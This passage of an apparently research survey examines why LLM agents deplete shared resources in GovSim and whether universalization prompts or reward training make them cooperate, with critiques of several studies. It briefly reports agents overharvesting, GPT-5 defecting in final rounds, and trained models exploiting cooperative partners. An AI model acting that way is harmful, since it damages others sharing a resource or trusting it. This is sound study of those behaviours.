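Prompts that set a preference or assign a role work by changing how an agent treats the others. But the agents' planning may matter more than their attitudes. They may empty the lake of fish because they haven't worked out what will happen next month. If so, giving them the calculation in the prompt should help more than asking them to be kind.

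The best argument for this view is that a quick collapse hurts selfish agents too. Agents that empty the GovSim lake in the first month lose five sixths of their possible income, so poor reasoning is at least as plausible an explanation as greed.

### Collapse within a month

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 exhausted the shared resource. Eleven of the sixteen in their tables sustained it for less than two months on average, and never for the full year. The other five sustained it for the full year in some runs. The table gives the survival rates of those five, with five runs per scenario.

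| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Polluted river | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The three scenarios have the same arithmetic, but agents' results differ between them. An agent with a stable concern for its neighbours would have little reason to conserve shared fish but not shared pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to keep track of fish, whereas shepherds have to relate sheep to grass. This fits the view that agents lack foresight, although Claude-3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the fish.

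The agents can't talk before the first harvest, so a collapse in the first month depends only on each agent's first decision. All five agents are the same model with nearly the same prompt, and Piatti and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable next word. So if a model fails in the first month, its 25 decisions (five agents in five runs) are mostly the same answer repeated.

That answer isn't necessarily a mistake. If the other four agents each ask for 100 tons, asking for less won't save any fish, and asking for 100 is the best way to get some. An agent with perfect foresight but no trust in the others could therefore help empty the lake in the first month.

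### The four skill tests

Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests outside the game to find out what the failing models couldn't do. Each test had 150 problems with varying numbers. All of them began with the usual rules and the current stock, but there were no other agents and no conversation.

- Given the stock and an equal catch for everyone, the model had to calculate next month's stock. With 80 tons in the lake and 5 tons caught by each of the five fishermen, for example, 55 tons remain, and the answer is 100 because of the lake's limit.
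- The model had to choose its own catch, and passed if the catch was sustainable.
- The model had to find the most that each fisherman could take without shrinking the stock, assuming that all of them took the same amount.
- The last test asked the same question without that assumption, so the model had to supply it.

The table gives results for six models in the fishery. The bottom row gives $R^2$, the share of variation in survival time that a linear fit on the test scores explains. This row uses averages over the three scenarios.

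| Model | Next month's stock | Limit, equal catches stated | Limit, equal catches not stated | Own catch sustainable | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 94% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
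| $R^2$ with survival | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.92 | |

The test in which the model chooses its own catch has the highest correlation but is the least informative. It uses the same question as the game with a different stock, so the correlation mostly shows that models which take too much in the test also take too much in the game. The result can't distinguish a model that fails to predict the collapse from one that predicts it and takes too much anyway.

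The other three tests measure reasoning, and they also predict survival. But the models that reason better are also newer, larger and more extensively trained in other ways, and any of these differences could have made them more restrained. In addition, most models survived for about a month, so a few successful ones largely determine the slope of the line relating test scores to survival.

Llama-3-70B found the sustainable limit every time when told that catches were equal, and three-quarters of the time when not told. Yet it chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of problems and never survived past the first month. It could calculate the limit when asked, but apparently didn't do so when choosing a catch. A critic of the view that agents lack foresight could take this as evidence of indifference. A defender could reply that foresight includes thinking to calculate the limit without being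 asked.

GPT-3.5 had a different problem. Its score on the limit went from 1% to 61% when the question said that everyone took the same amount. Imagining that everyone does the same thing is the central step in universalization, so for this model that step alone made much of the arithmetic possible. (The version without the assumption is also a vaguer question, since one fisherman can safely take more if the others take less.)

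### One added sentence

Piatti and colleagues then tried universalization, an idea from moral psychology, because they expected it to make long-term consequences more noticeable to the model. Earlier research had found that universalization shapes people's judgements in social dilemmas.

In the fishery, each agent's memory included an added warning that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The program replaced F with a number calculated from the current stock. The warning didn't include an instruction to fish less, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

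Average survival rose by about 4 months and each agent's total catch by about 29 tons (or the equivalent in grass or water). Efficiency, which reflects the same gain, rose by 24 percentage points. These averages exclude GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery, because both already survived as long as possible there. The average survival gains, calculated from the published tables, were 6.0 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the polluted river.

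The averages hide large differences between models. In the fishery, the results included these:

| Model | Months, default | Months, with sentence | Tons per agent, default | Tons per agent, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 108.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 42.8 |
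| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.4 | 117.2 |

Claude-3 Haiku could almost never calculate the limit, but it stayed close to it once the sentence included the number. This is what we'd expect if the problem had been that it didn't know the limit.

GPT-4o's result is probably better evidence. Its agents had never let the lake collapse, but they caught only about 6 tons a month when they could have taken 10. With the universalization sentence added, they took almost 10. An appeal to conscience would be unlikely to raise the catch, but information about how much was safe could correct both greed and excessive caution.

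Information wasn't always enough, though. The sentence didn't improve survival in 8 of the 40 combinations of model and scenario behind the average. Some of these involved small models that may have been unable to use it. But another was Llama-3-70B in the pasture scenario, where the resource still collapsed in the first month. With the same model, the sentence made the fish and the river last twelve months instead of one. The pasture version of the sentence is longer and clumsier than the others, which may have confused the model.

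### Whose limit is it?

Piatti and colleagues write that F equals the sustainability threshold, which they define for the whole group. For a full lake, F would then be 50 tons. Agents would read a warning against everyone catching more than 50 tons each, which is true but useless, since five catches of that size would need 250 tons. An agent might even conclude that 50 tons each was safe.

The number in the agents' prompt was almost certainly 10, their individual share. The published fishery prompt has only the letter F in place of the number, but the pasture version refers to each shepherd's flocks "consuming 10 hectares of grass", and the river version includes a warning against more than 10 widgets per factory owner. The correct answer in the skill tests on the limit must also be an individual share, because the questions are about how much each fisherman can take.

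In the rerun by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agents by default caught exactly 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. The program counted every one of those catches as over-usage, so its limit must have been below 20 tons. With the universalization sentence, the same agents caught exactly 120 tons each over the year, or 10 a month.

The sentence warns about collapse and also suggests an equal share for each agent, calculated as half the stock (the safe total) divided by five. All five agents can settle on this split before they have spoken to each other. The sentence therefore supplies a forecast, a fair share and a way to coordinate, and any of these could explain its effect.

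But the sentence doesn't supply a good plan. If the stock has fallen to 50 tons, F becomes 5. Five agents who take 5 tons each leave 25, which doubles to 50, so the lake stays half empty. Agents with foresight would take nothing for one month so that the lake refills, then take 10 tons each per month. Over eleven months, that gives each agent 100 tons instead of 55. A run that starts with a depleted lake would show whether agents given the sentence think ahead or just copy the number in it.

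### What held up in later studies

In 2025, Curvo and colleagues tested the claims that only the largest models sustain the resource and that universalization helps models that would otherwise fail. They used only the fishery, with three runs per setting instead of five. They kept eight of the original models and added DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models. They dropped the Claude models, Mixtral and the two large Qwen models because of cost or size.

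Both claims held. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all twelve months by default, while the other six original models failed within two months. With the universalization prompt, GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models survived the full year, and Mistral-7B lasted 6.7 months instead of one. Neither Llama-2 model improved. The reported catches are less reliable than the survival times. Llama-2-13B is listed as catching 32.7 tons per agent by default before collapsing in the first month, which for five agents would total more than 160 tons from a lake that holds 100.

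Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons per agent by default, and the universalization sentence added only 0.6. With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted twelve months instead of one. So the sentence helped most where there was a mistake to correct, as the foresight view predicts. Translating the instructions into Japanese, which the researchers had thought might encourage a more collective outlook, did not significantly change the models' behaviour.

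Results from mixed groups suggest that agents can also learn the limit from each other. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took 20 tons in the first month. The others pointed out that 10 each would keep the lake full, and it took 10 the next month. All three groups survived the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one group in three survived, because the first harvest did more damage before anyone could speak.

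The strongest challenge to the foresight view comes from a scenario about household rubbish. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematical structure of the fishery scenario but replaced the fish with rubbish, which agents had to remove at a cost to themselves. Most of the models that had ruined the fishery, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, kept the house liveable for twelve months. An inability to foresee the joint effect of their actions doesn't easily explain why these models failed with fish but succeeded with rubbish.

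Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. But a tendency to name large numbers could also explain it, more simply. A model with this tendency would destroy the lake in the fishery and keep the house clean in the rubbish scenario, without foresight in either. The rubbish result is therefore weaker evidence against the view that agents lack foresight than it first appears, and a good survival time doesn't prove that a model planned ahead.

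A second reproduction challenges the claim about size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that several recent small models did much better than their predecessors, and that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sustained the resource. This 14-billion-parameter model was trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. Its success suggests that a model trained to reason can sustain a commons without any training in kindness, although other training improvements may have contributed.

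There appear to be no published default GovSim results for the frontier models of 2026. Huang and colleagues gave the agents in their fishery selfish or prosocial instructions, so their results don't show default behaviour. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent baseline, but it used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o's 53.3% dates from 2024 and is therefore a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 could already survive the fishery every time, so researchers would need a harder version to detect any improvement in survival among newer models.

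### The number and the word "everyone"

The original experiment compared the full sentence with no sentence, so it can't show whether the agents responded to the number or to the idea of everyone acting alike. To separate these, one control could give the limit without mentioning everyone, and another could ask about everyone acting alike without giving the limit. A third could keep the moral form but use a misleading number. For example, "If everyone fishes more than 15 tons, the lake will shrink" is true, but the lake also shrinks if everyone takes exactly 15.

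The table gives the predicted catch from a full lake for two simple agents. One copies whatever number it receives. The other can do the arithmetic and responds only to the question about everyone.

| Added text | Agent that copies the number | Agent that universalizes |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone fishes more than 10 tons, the lake will shrink | 10 | 10 |
| Ten tons is a fifth of what the lake can lose without shrinking | 10 | Default catch |
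| Consider what would happen if everyone fished as much as you | Default catch | 10 |
| If everyone fishes more than 15 tons, the lake will shrink | 15 | 10 |

Silverio et al. ran experiments close to the first two controls. They confirmed that the universalization prompt improves results, but concluded that most of the improvement came from the numerical instructions and not from the principle. They also tried other kinds of social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that the prompt helps more through the information it gives than through its moral form, at least for the small open models they tested.

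Stronger models may have less need for an explicit limit. van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, along with a "veil of ignorance" prompt, which is based on the idea of choosing rules without knowing your position in society. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. This makes sense if newer models can work out the limit themselves. If so, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way might affect a strong model more than the weak ones on which the question became famous, because a model that can't calculate the result gains nothing from being asked to imagine it.

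In the fishery that Huang and colleagues ran, prosocial instructions added roughly 4 months and 24 tons per agent compared with selfish ones, about the same effect as the universalization sentence. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two experiments used different starting points and the prosocial prompt also stated a different reward. Still, none of this shows that information or reasoning helps more than goodwill.

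Shen and colleagues came closer to testing goodwill alone. They told each agent how favourably the agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other, or how far they followed each other's proposals, but added nothing about fishing limits. In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave clearly better sustainability scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation. But the benefit of positive relations over no description at all depended on the model. In groups of five, LLaMA-3.3-70B improved substantially in several settings, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and the other two models sometimes got worse. Hostility can evidently ruin a commons even when the game's numbers stay the same, but goodwill doesn't reliably make up for not knowing the limit.

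An experiment could compare the two interventions directly by having selfish, default and prosocial agents each play with and without being told the limit. If agents fail because they lack foresight, even the selfish group should succeed when told the limit, while the prosocial group should still fail without it whenever the model can't calculate it.

### A known last month

For most of the year, an informed selfish agent and a universalizing one may behave identically, because both want fish next month. If the agents were told which month was the last, the selfish agent would no longer have a reason to hold back. Suppose the lake is full and the other four agents will each take 10 tons. A selfish agent that knows the game is ending takes the remaining 60 tons. An agent that asks what would happen to the lake if everyone did that takes 10.

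This test has a flaw if the agents care only about their catch. Fish left in the water after the last month are worth nothing to them, so they would all do better by taking 20 tons each than 10. *Homo moralis*, which universalizes payoffs, would also empty the lake. An agent that stopped at 10 would therefore be acting out of concern for the lake itself or following a rule it had learned earlier.

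A small change to the rules would fix this. After the final harvest, the remaining fish could double again, and the program could divide them equally among the agents. Each ton left in the water would become 2 tons, but an agent would receive only 0.4 of them, so a selfish agent should still take as much as it can. If everyone took 10 tons, though, each would receive another 20 from the final division and end with 30, compared with 20 if everyone took 20. An agent that gives enough weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did should therefore take 10.

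The test would also have to fix what the other agents do, for instance by using four programs that always take 10 tons. If five selfish agents all know which month is last and expect each other to plan, they can reason backwards, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and empty the lake in the first month, so a collapse would be a sign of foresight.

The standard form of GovSim doesn't allow this comparison, because its prompt never mentions a last month. Each prompt includes the date, and the run starts in January, so an agent could guess in December that the run was about to end, but nothing in the rules supports that guess.

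Sakai and colleagues observed that GPT-5 tends to defect in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. A model might also defect at the end of a fishery game if it knew when the game would end. In that case, a good survival record up to that point would show that it could plan, but not that it cared what happened to anyone else.

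## The view that prosocial orientation has to be trained into the weights

A prompt can affect a model only while its text is in the context. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* argues for training instead. A prompt that works in a prisoner's dilemma may fail in a pricing game, where other considerations matter. A model whose weights encode a preference should not need new instructions for each game. It would resemble the earlier learning agents in Harvest and Cleanup, which learned from social rewards during training, not from written instructions.

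The study behind this argument also tested prompts that described GPT-4o as either purely self-interested or balancing self-interest with universalization. Under both descriptions, GPT-4o cooperated often and responded little to payoffs. But this may be a failure of those descriptions rather than of prompting in general. When Huang and colleagues directly instructed models, including GPT-4o, to maximise their own payoff, pairs without a contract never reached the cooperative outcome.

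Training can change how a model plays, even when nobody intends it to. OpenAI optimised o3-mini and o4-mini for science, mathematics and coding, and they almost never cooperated in most of the games where GPT-4o almost always did. It is less clear whether training can make a model put an exact weight on another player's payoff.

### Four rewards for one round

Tennant and colleagues provide the best evidence for the training view, because their models learned to cooperate even when prompted to maximize points. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, on the repeated 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma. To keep the model from reproducing text about the game from its training data, they left out the game's name and called the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect). In the prompt, they gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves, then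 asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". They used the same question with every training reward.

Each training run had 1,000 episodes. In an episode against tit for tat, the model played five rounds, starting from a random pair of previous moves. A program gave each answer a reward, which was −6 for anything other than the two action names. The proximal policy optimization algorithm then made answers with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

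The main experiments used four rewards:

- the model's own points
- a penalty of 3 for defecting when the opponent had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0 (Tennant and colleagues call this the deontological reward)
- the sum of both players' points (the utilitarian reward)
- the model's own points together with the penalty

The table gives the rewards for one round after the opponent has cooperated in the round before.

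| Model's move, opponent's move | Own points | Penalty only | Sum of points | Own points and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

When the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating is worth 2 more than defecting, whatever the opponent does in the current round. This gives the model the incentives of an altruist who puts a weight of 1 on the other player's payoff, far above this game's threshold of 1/3. The combined reward also favours cooperation by 2, but only if the opponent cooperated in the previous round. If the opponent defected, the penalty doesn't apply and defecting is worth 1 more. In that case, the penalty alone favours neither move, since both are worth 0.

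Only the sum includes the other player's payoff. The penalty enforces a rule about conduct, and a program can apply it without knowing the players' payoffs.

### What the models learned

When rewarded for its own points, the model learned to defect against tit for tat, which is a bad outcome for a selfish player in a long game. Tennant and colleagues call this a classic equilibrium, which is true of a single round but not of a long game against tit for tat. The model probably learned to defect because training seems to have credited each answer only with the reward from its own round, so it couldn't learn that defecting would lead its opponent to defect in return. If so, cooperation under the other rewards can't have come from planning ahead, which makes the experiment a cleaner test of social rewards.

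With the penalty, the model quickly learned to almost never defect against cooperators. During training it also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the reward did not depend on what it did after a defection. Training with the sum led to mutual cooperation with tit for tat, apparently more slowly.

The combined reward produced cooperation about half the time, again with few defections against a cooperator. About half is the rate we would expect from this reward. A model that cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection is itself playing tit for tat. Two such players who start from a random pair of moves will cooperate forever, defect forever or alternate, depending on the pair, and the average cooperation rate over all four pairs is exactly 50%.

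Tennant and colleagues got similar results when they trained two models against each other, though the models defected slightly more under the sum and combined rewards.

They also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness. They rewarded it for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward, either the penalty or the sum, for another 500. Cooperation rose but didn't reach the level of models given the moral reward from the start, perhaps because those models had twice as long to learn from it. In later tests, though, the retrained models played much like the others.

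In all these runs, the prompt still asked for the highest score. Defecting earns that in a single round, but the models with moral rewards learned to cooperate, so a reward can evidently override an instruction. However, the instruction never varied during training, so the models may have learned to ignore it, and the runs don't show how they would respond to a new contrary instruction.

Nor does the study show that training works better than prompting. Tennant and colleagues gave the untrained model a prompt describing it as a utilitarian, and another describing it as a follower of conditional reciprocity. Neither produced usable answers, and neither did the ordinary prompt. The untrained model couldn't reliably name one of the two actions, so its values never came into play. (Both moral prompts also ended with the usual question about the highest score.)

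### New games and swapped names

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other games, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. If the model trained on the total payoff had learned to value it, it should choose the action that produces the larger total. The last two columns of the table give the average total for each action, calculated from the published payoffs.

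| Game | Total if both choose action3 | Total if they differ | Total if both choose action4 | Average from action3 | Average from action4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Against a random opponent, always choosing action3 is the best policy or tied for best in every game except the last, defective coordination. That makes it the only new game that can distinguish a model that values the total from one that always picks the "cooperative" action. The model trained on the sum chose action3 almost every time in that game too, which produces an average total of 1 instead of 4. It had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but not to maximise the total.

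This failure is only weak evidence against training in general. The payoffs never changed during training, so a model could earn the highest possible reward from the sum by always answering "action1", without reading the table or learning a weight.

The model trained on the penalty did better at what it was trained to do. It almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games, though it mostly defected after a defection. But the rule against defecting against a cooperator is the same in every game, so the model could follow it without using the payoffs. The model that always cooperated followed this rule just as well.

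Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned the actions' names and positions. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training names, so that "action2" meant cooperate, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared worse. The models had kept choosing the names that earned rewards in training. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect even with the new names. The selfish models cooperated more than the moral ones, apparently because they kept choosing the action in the same corner of the table. An agent that valued its partner's payoff would have made the same choice whatever the actions were called and wherever they appeared in the table.

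The results were better when Tennant and colleagues described the payoffs in sentences and called the opponent a friend; the models played much as they had with the payoff table. In a story without numbers about flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction they had been trained. So the training affected choices beyond the exact prompt it used, but the effect weakened as the wording became less similar.

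Training also affected choices in a "game" with no payoffs. Asked to choose between action3 and action4, the model trained on the penalty usually chose action3. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a cooperative tendency carried into a new setting or just a tendency to pick the lower number.

### Learning from computed answers

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* avoided one of these problems by changing the payoffs from one example to the next. The researchers wrote 400 examples for a self-interested player and 400 for *homo moralis* with $\kappa = 1/2$, all for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each example included the calculation as well as the answer, so GPT-4o learned to imitate the reasoning too.

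In one example, exploiting a cooperator earns 90 points, mutual cooperation 81, mutual defection 38 and being exploited 34. The other player's expected behaviour comes from an experiment with people, who on average believed that second movers would cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. Cooperating first is therefore worth $0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$ points, compared with $0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$ for defecting. The self-interested player cooperates if it moves first but always defects if it moves second. *Homo moralis* would also cooperate first, but would return cooperation when moving second. (By the formula, that strategy is worth about 65 to it and the selfish one about 57.)

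Most possible payoffs would have taught the model little, because different kinds of players would make the same choices. The researchers therefore selected 80% of the examples so that the target player's best strategy differed from that of an altruist, an inequity-averse player and the other alternatives. This is a sensible approach, since a single prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish an altruist from *homo moralis*.

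They tested the trained models in the same type of game and two others. In the trust game, one player can invest points, which then grow, and the other decides whether to return a share or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and both get only 10 if the other refuses. Each percentage is an average over six sets of payoffs.

| Decision | Purely selfish player | GPT-4o trained to be selfish | GPT-4o trained as *homo moralis* | Untrained GPT-4o | People |
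|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 0% | 0% | 89% | 98% | 31% |
| Trust game: return a share | 0% | 55% | 88% | 95% | 33% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 100% | 56% | 49% | 92% | 91% |

In the training game, the selfish model made the correct choice every time as second mover. Deciding whether to return a share in the trust game has the same structure, since the other player has already cooperated and keeping everything earns more. Yet the model returned a share 55% of the time, and did so more often when keeping everything was worth 90 points (77%) than when it was worth 80 (33%). None of the orientations discussed so far would produce that pattern. The model also refused every offer of 15 points in the ultimatum game, although refusing left it with 10.

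The moral model did better in the training game, where it learned to vary its cooperation with the payoffs. With payoffs of 90 for exploiting, 45 for cooperating and 10 for being exploited, it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. The formula supports this, because if everyone exploited cooperators, a player who was equally likely to move first or second would average 50 points, more than the 45 from universal cooperation. When the researchers raised the reward for cooperating to 55, the model always returned cooperation. By the formula and the model's own stated beliefs, it should still have defected, because universal cooperation was only slightly better and the temptation to exploit was large. The model was right to cooperate more as the reward rose, but it switched at too low a reward.

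Outside that game, the trained model's behaviour is hard to reconcile with *homo moralis*. The researchers explain that a Kantian player in the ultimatum game would propose an unequal split and accept any offer. The model always proposed an equal split and refused about half of the unequal offers.

The pricing experiment is a stronger case. Two models acted as competing firms for 300 rounds, in a market where selfish firms playing a single round would charge 1.47 and a monopolist controlling both would charge 1.93. Under a prompt that encouraged competition, the moral models charged well below 1.47. The researchers treat this as a promising way to reduce collusion. But a firm that follows the *homo moralis* formula considers the profit it would make if both firms charged its price. That profit is highest at 1.93, so the firm should charge more than a selfish firm would in a single round.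 The formula doesn't include customers' interests. The models behaved more like a decent shopkeeper than like the player whose choices they were trained on, which suggests that training can instil a role as well as a preference.

The researchers also posed dilemmas about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger group of pedestrians. GPT-4o answered that the car should save more lives both before and after training, so this question did not distinguish the models, but questions about buying a car did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the selfish model's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral model's willingness was about 66 in both cases. The researchers attribute the selfish model's drop to self-interest, but a self-interested passenger should want a car that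 protects its passengers, and the selfish model's willingness to buy that car was 0.

When the researchers fitted a single utility function to the moral model's choices in the three main games, the estimate of $\kappa$ rose from 0.05 before training to 0.41, near the intended 0.5. The guilt weight fell from 0.61 to only 0.44, although the training examples implied 0. The training therefore added something like universalization but removed little of GPT-4o's existing dislike of being ahead.

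### Moral dilemmas without payoffs

In *MoralReason* (2026, first released in November 2025), An and Du criticise both studies for staying within game theory. They argue that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the models had learned a general principle. The results with swapped names and in the defective coordination game support this criticism, since the models did worst where the answers they had learned in training no longer worked.

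An and Du's alternative was to train on written moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and used Claude Sonnet 4 to work out which of two options would be chosen by a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges by duties) and a virtue ethicist (who judges by what an action shows about character). The three disagreed on 171 dilemmas. An and Du trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 119 of these and tested it on 50 others, using a prompt that mentioned no moral theory.

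Training used group relative policy optimization, which has the model answer the same question several times and favours the answers that score above the group's average. Choosing the target theory's option earned 3 points, and choosing the other lost 1. Words associated with the theory earned 0.3 points each, up to 2 points.

The alignment score compares the model's agreement with the three theories, and the scores for the three add up to 1. Training for utilitarianism raised its score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise its score above the initial 0.586.

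These scores exaggerate the change because the formula magnifies differences in agreement. A score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. If the formula's scaling constant were 0.1, a lead of about 40 percentage points over each of the other theories would produce that score. An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through and ended lower.

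A shortcut may also explain part of the result. The first option matched deontology in 75% of the dilemmas they analyzed and utilitarianism in only 58%. If those shares hold for the whole collection, the difference has to come from the quarter of dilemmas on which the theories disagree, where the first option would match deontology about 65 percentage points more often than utilitarianism. Unless the training shuffled the options, a model could then raise its utilitarian score considerably by learning to pick the second option, which would be the same kind of mistake as always choosing action3.

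*MoralReason* does show transfer to stories the model hadn't seen, with a reward that also covered its reasoning. But the training and test stories came from the same collection and had the same format. None involved another player who could respond, so a model could pass this test and still overfish a shared lake in a commons game.

### When the other player is learning too

Neither the penalty nor the sum protects a model from a partner who takes advantage of it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) focus on this problem in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained several open models in three two-player games, using ordinary reinforcement learning on each player's own payoff. All the models became greedy, although they had started with cooperative tendencies. This extends Tennant and colleagues' finding of selfish behavior to more models and richer games.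 Developers could therefore remove a model's default cooperation by accident, just by training it to do well for its user.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its moves renamed A and B. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls, which may be worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. Both players state how many they want, and if their requests add up to more than there are, the program divides the items in proportion to the requests. If there are ten hats and both players ask for all of them, each gets five, and together they earn 55 points. If the player who values hats less asks for none, the other can take all ten and earn 100. Values change every round, so both players gain over time by leaving items to whoever values them more, but each is tempted to ask for everything.

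The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much coins are worth to it, and the players exchange messages before proposing a split. They can divide the coins well only if they tell each other the truth about their hands.

Piche and colleagues describe a cooperative version of ordinary training in which every player's reward is the sum of all payoffs, as in the utilitarian reward. Their preferred method, Advantage Alignment, leaves each player's reward as its own payoff and changes the learning rule instead. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training makes player 1's action more likely in proportion to its own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

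$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well player 1 has done recently, so the other player's gain counts in favour of an action when recent rounds have gone well and against it when they have gone badly.

Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If player 1's advantage in the only previous round was +1, the extra term is $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.9 = 1.62$. The total is 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous advantage was −1, the total is −2.62, and training makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, this teaches something close to conditional cooperation.

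Across the three games, models trained this way earned higher joint payoffs than greedy models while resisting exploitation. A fixed model also resisted exploitation by a selfish learner training against it, and led that learner to become more cooperative. By contrast, greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, when it ran with little reasoning. Piche and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-120B was too cooperative.

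This result complicates the claim that a prosocial orientation has to come from a social reward. The players became good partners without valuing anyone else's payoff for its own sake. The method needs the other player's rewards during training, but afterwards the model receives only the information any player would have.

The studies differ in where, if anywhere, another player's payoff enters the training.

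| Training | Model | What training favours | Does another player's payoff enter the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues, own points | Gemma 2 2B | Own points | No |
| Tennant and colleagues, penalty | Gemma 2 2B | Not defecting on a cooperator | No |
| Tennant and colleagues, sum | Gemma 2 2B | Both players' points | Yes, with equal weight |
| *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* | GPT-4o | Imitating computed choices | No reward, and *homo moralis* counts only its own payoff |
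| An and Du | Qwen3-4B | Matching a moral theory's choice and vocabulary | No payoffs at all |
| Piche and colleagues, ordinary training | Several open models | Own payoff | No |
| Piche and colleagues, cooperative version | Open models | Everyone's payoffs | Yes, with equal weight |
| Piche and colleagues, Advantage Alignment | Open models | Own payoff, adjusted for the other's advantage | No, only the learning rule |

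Only two of these methods include another player's payoff in the reward, and both give it the same weight as the model's own. None trains a model on an intermediate weight, so language models still have no direct counterpart to the range of SVO angles that McKee and colleagues gave their agents.

### Training compared with prompting

Training takes more resources than writing a prompt, but the amount can be modest. Tennant and colleagues used a single graphics processor per run, and 400 computed examples were enough to change GPT-4o. Designing the reward and repeating the work for each new model may take more effort than the training itself. Training can also fail outright. Gemma never produced a legal move in about one in six early runs, so it had nothing useful to learn from. A prompt takes almost no effort to change, and a developer can use one without access to the weights or a fine-tuning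 service.

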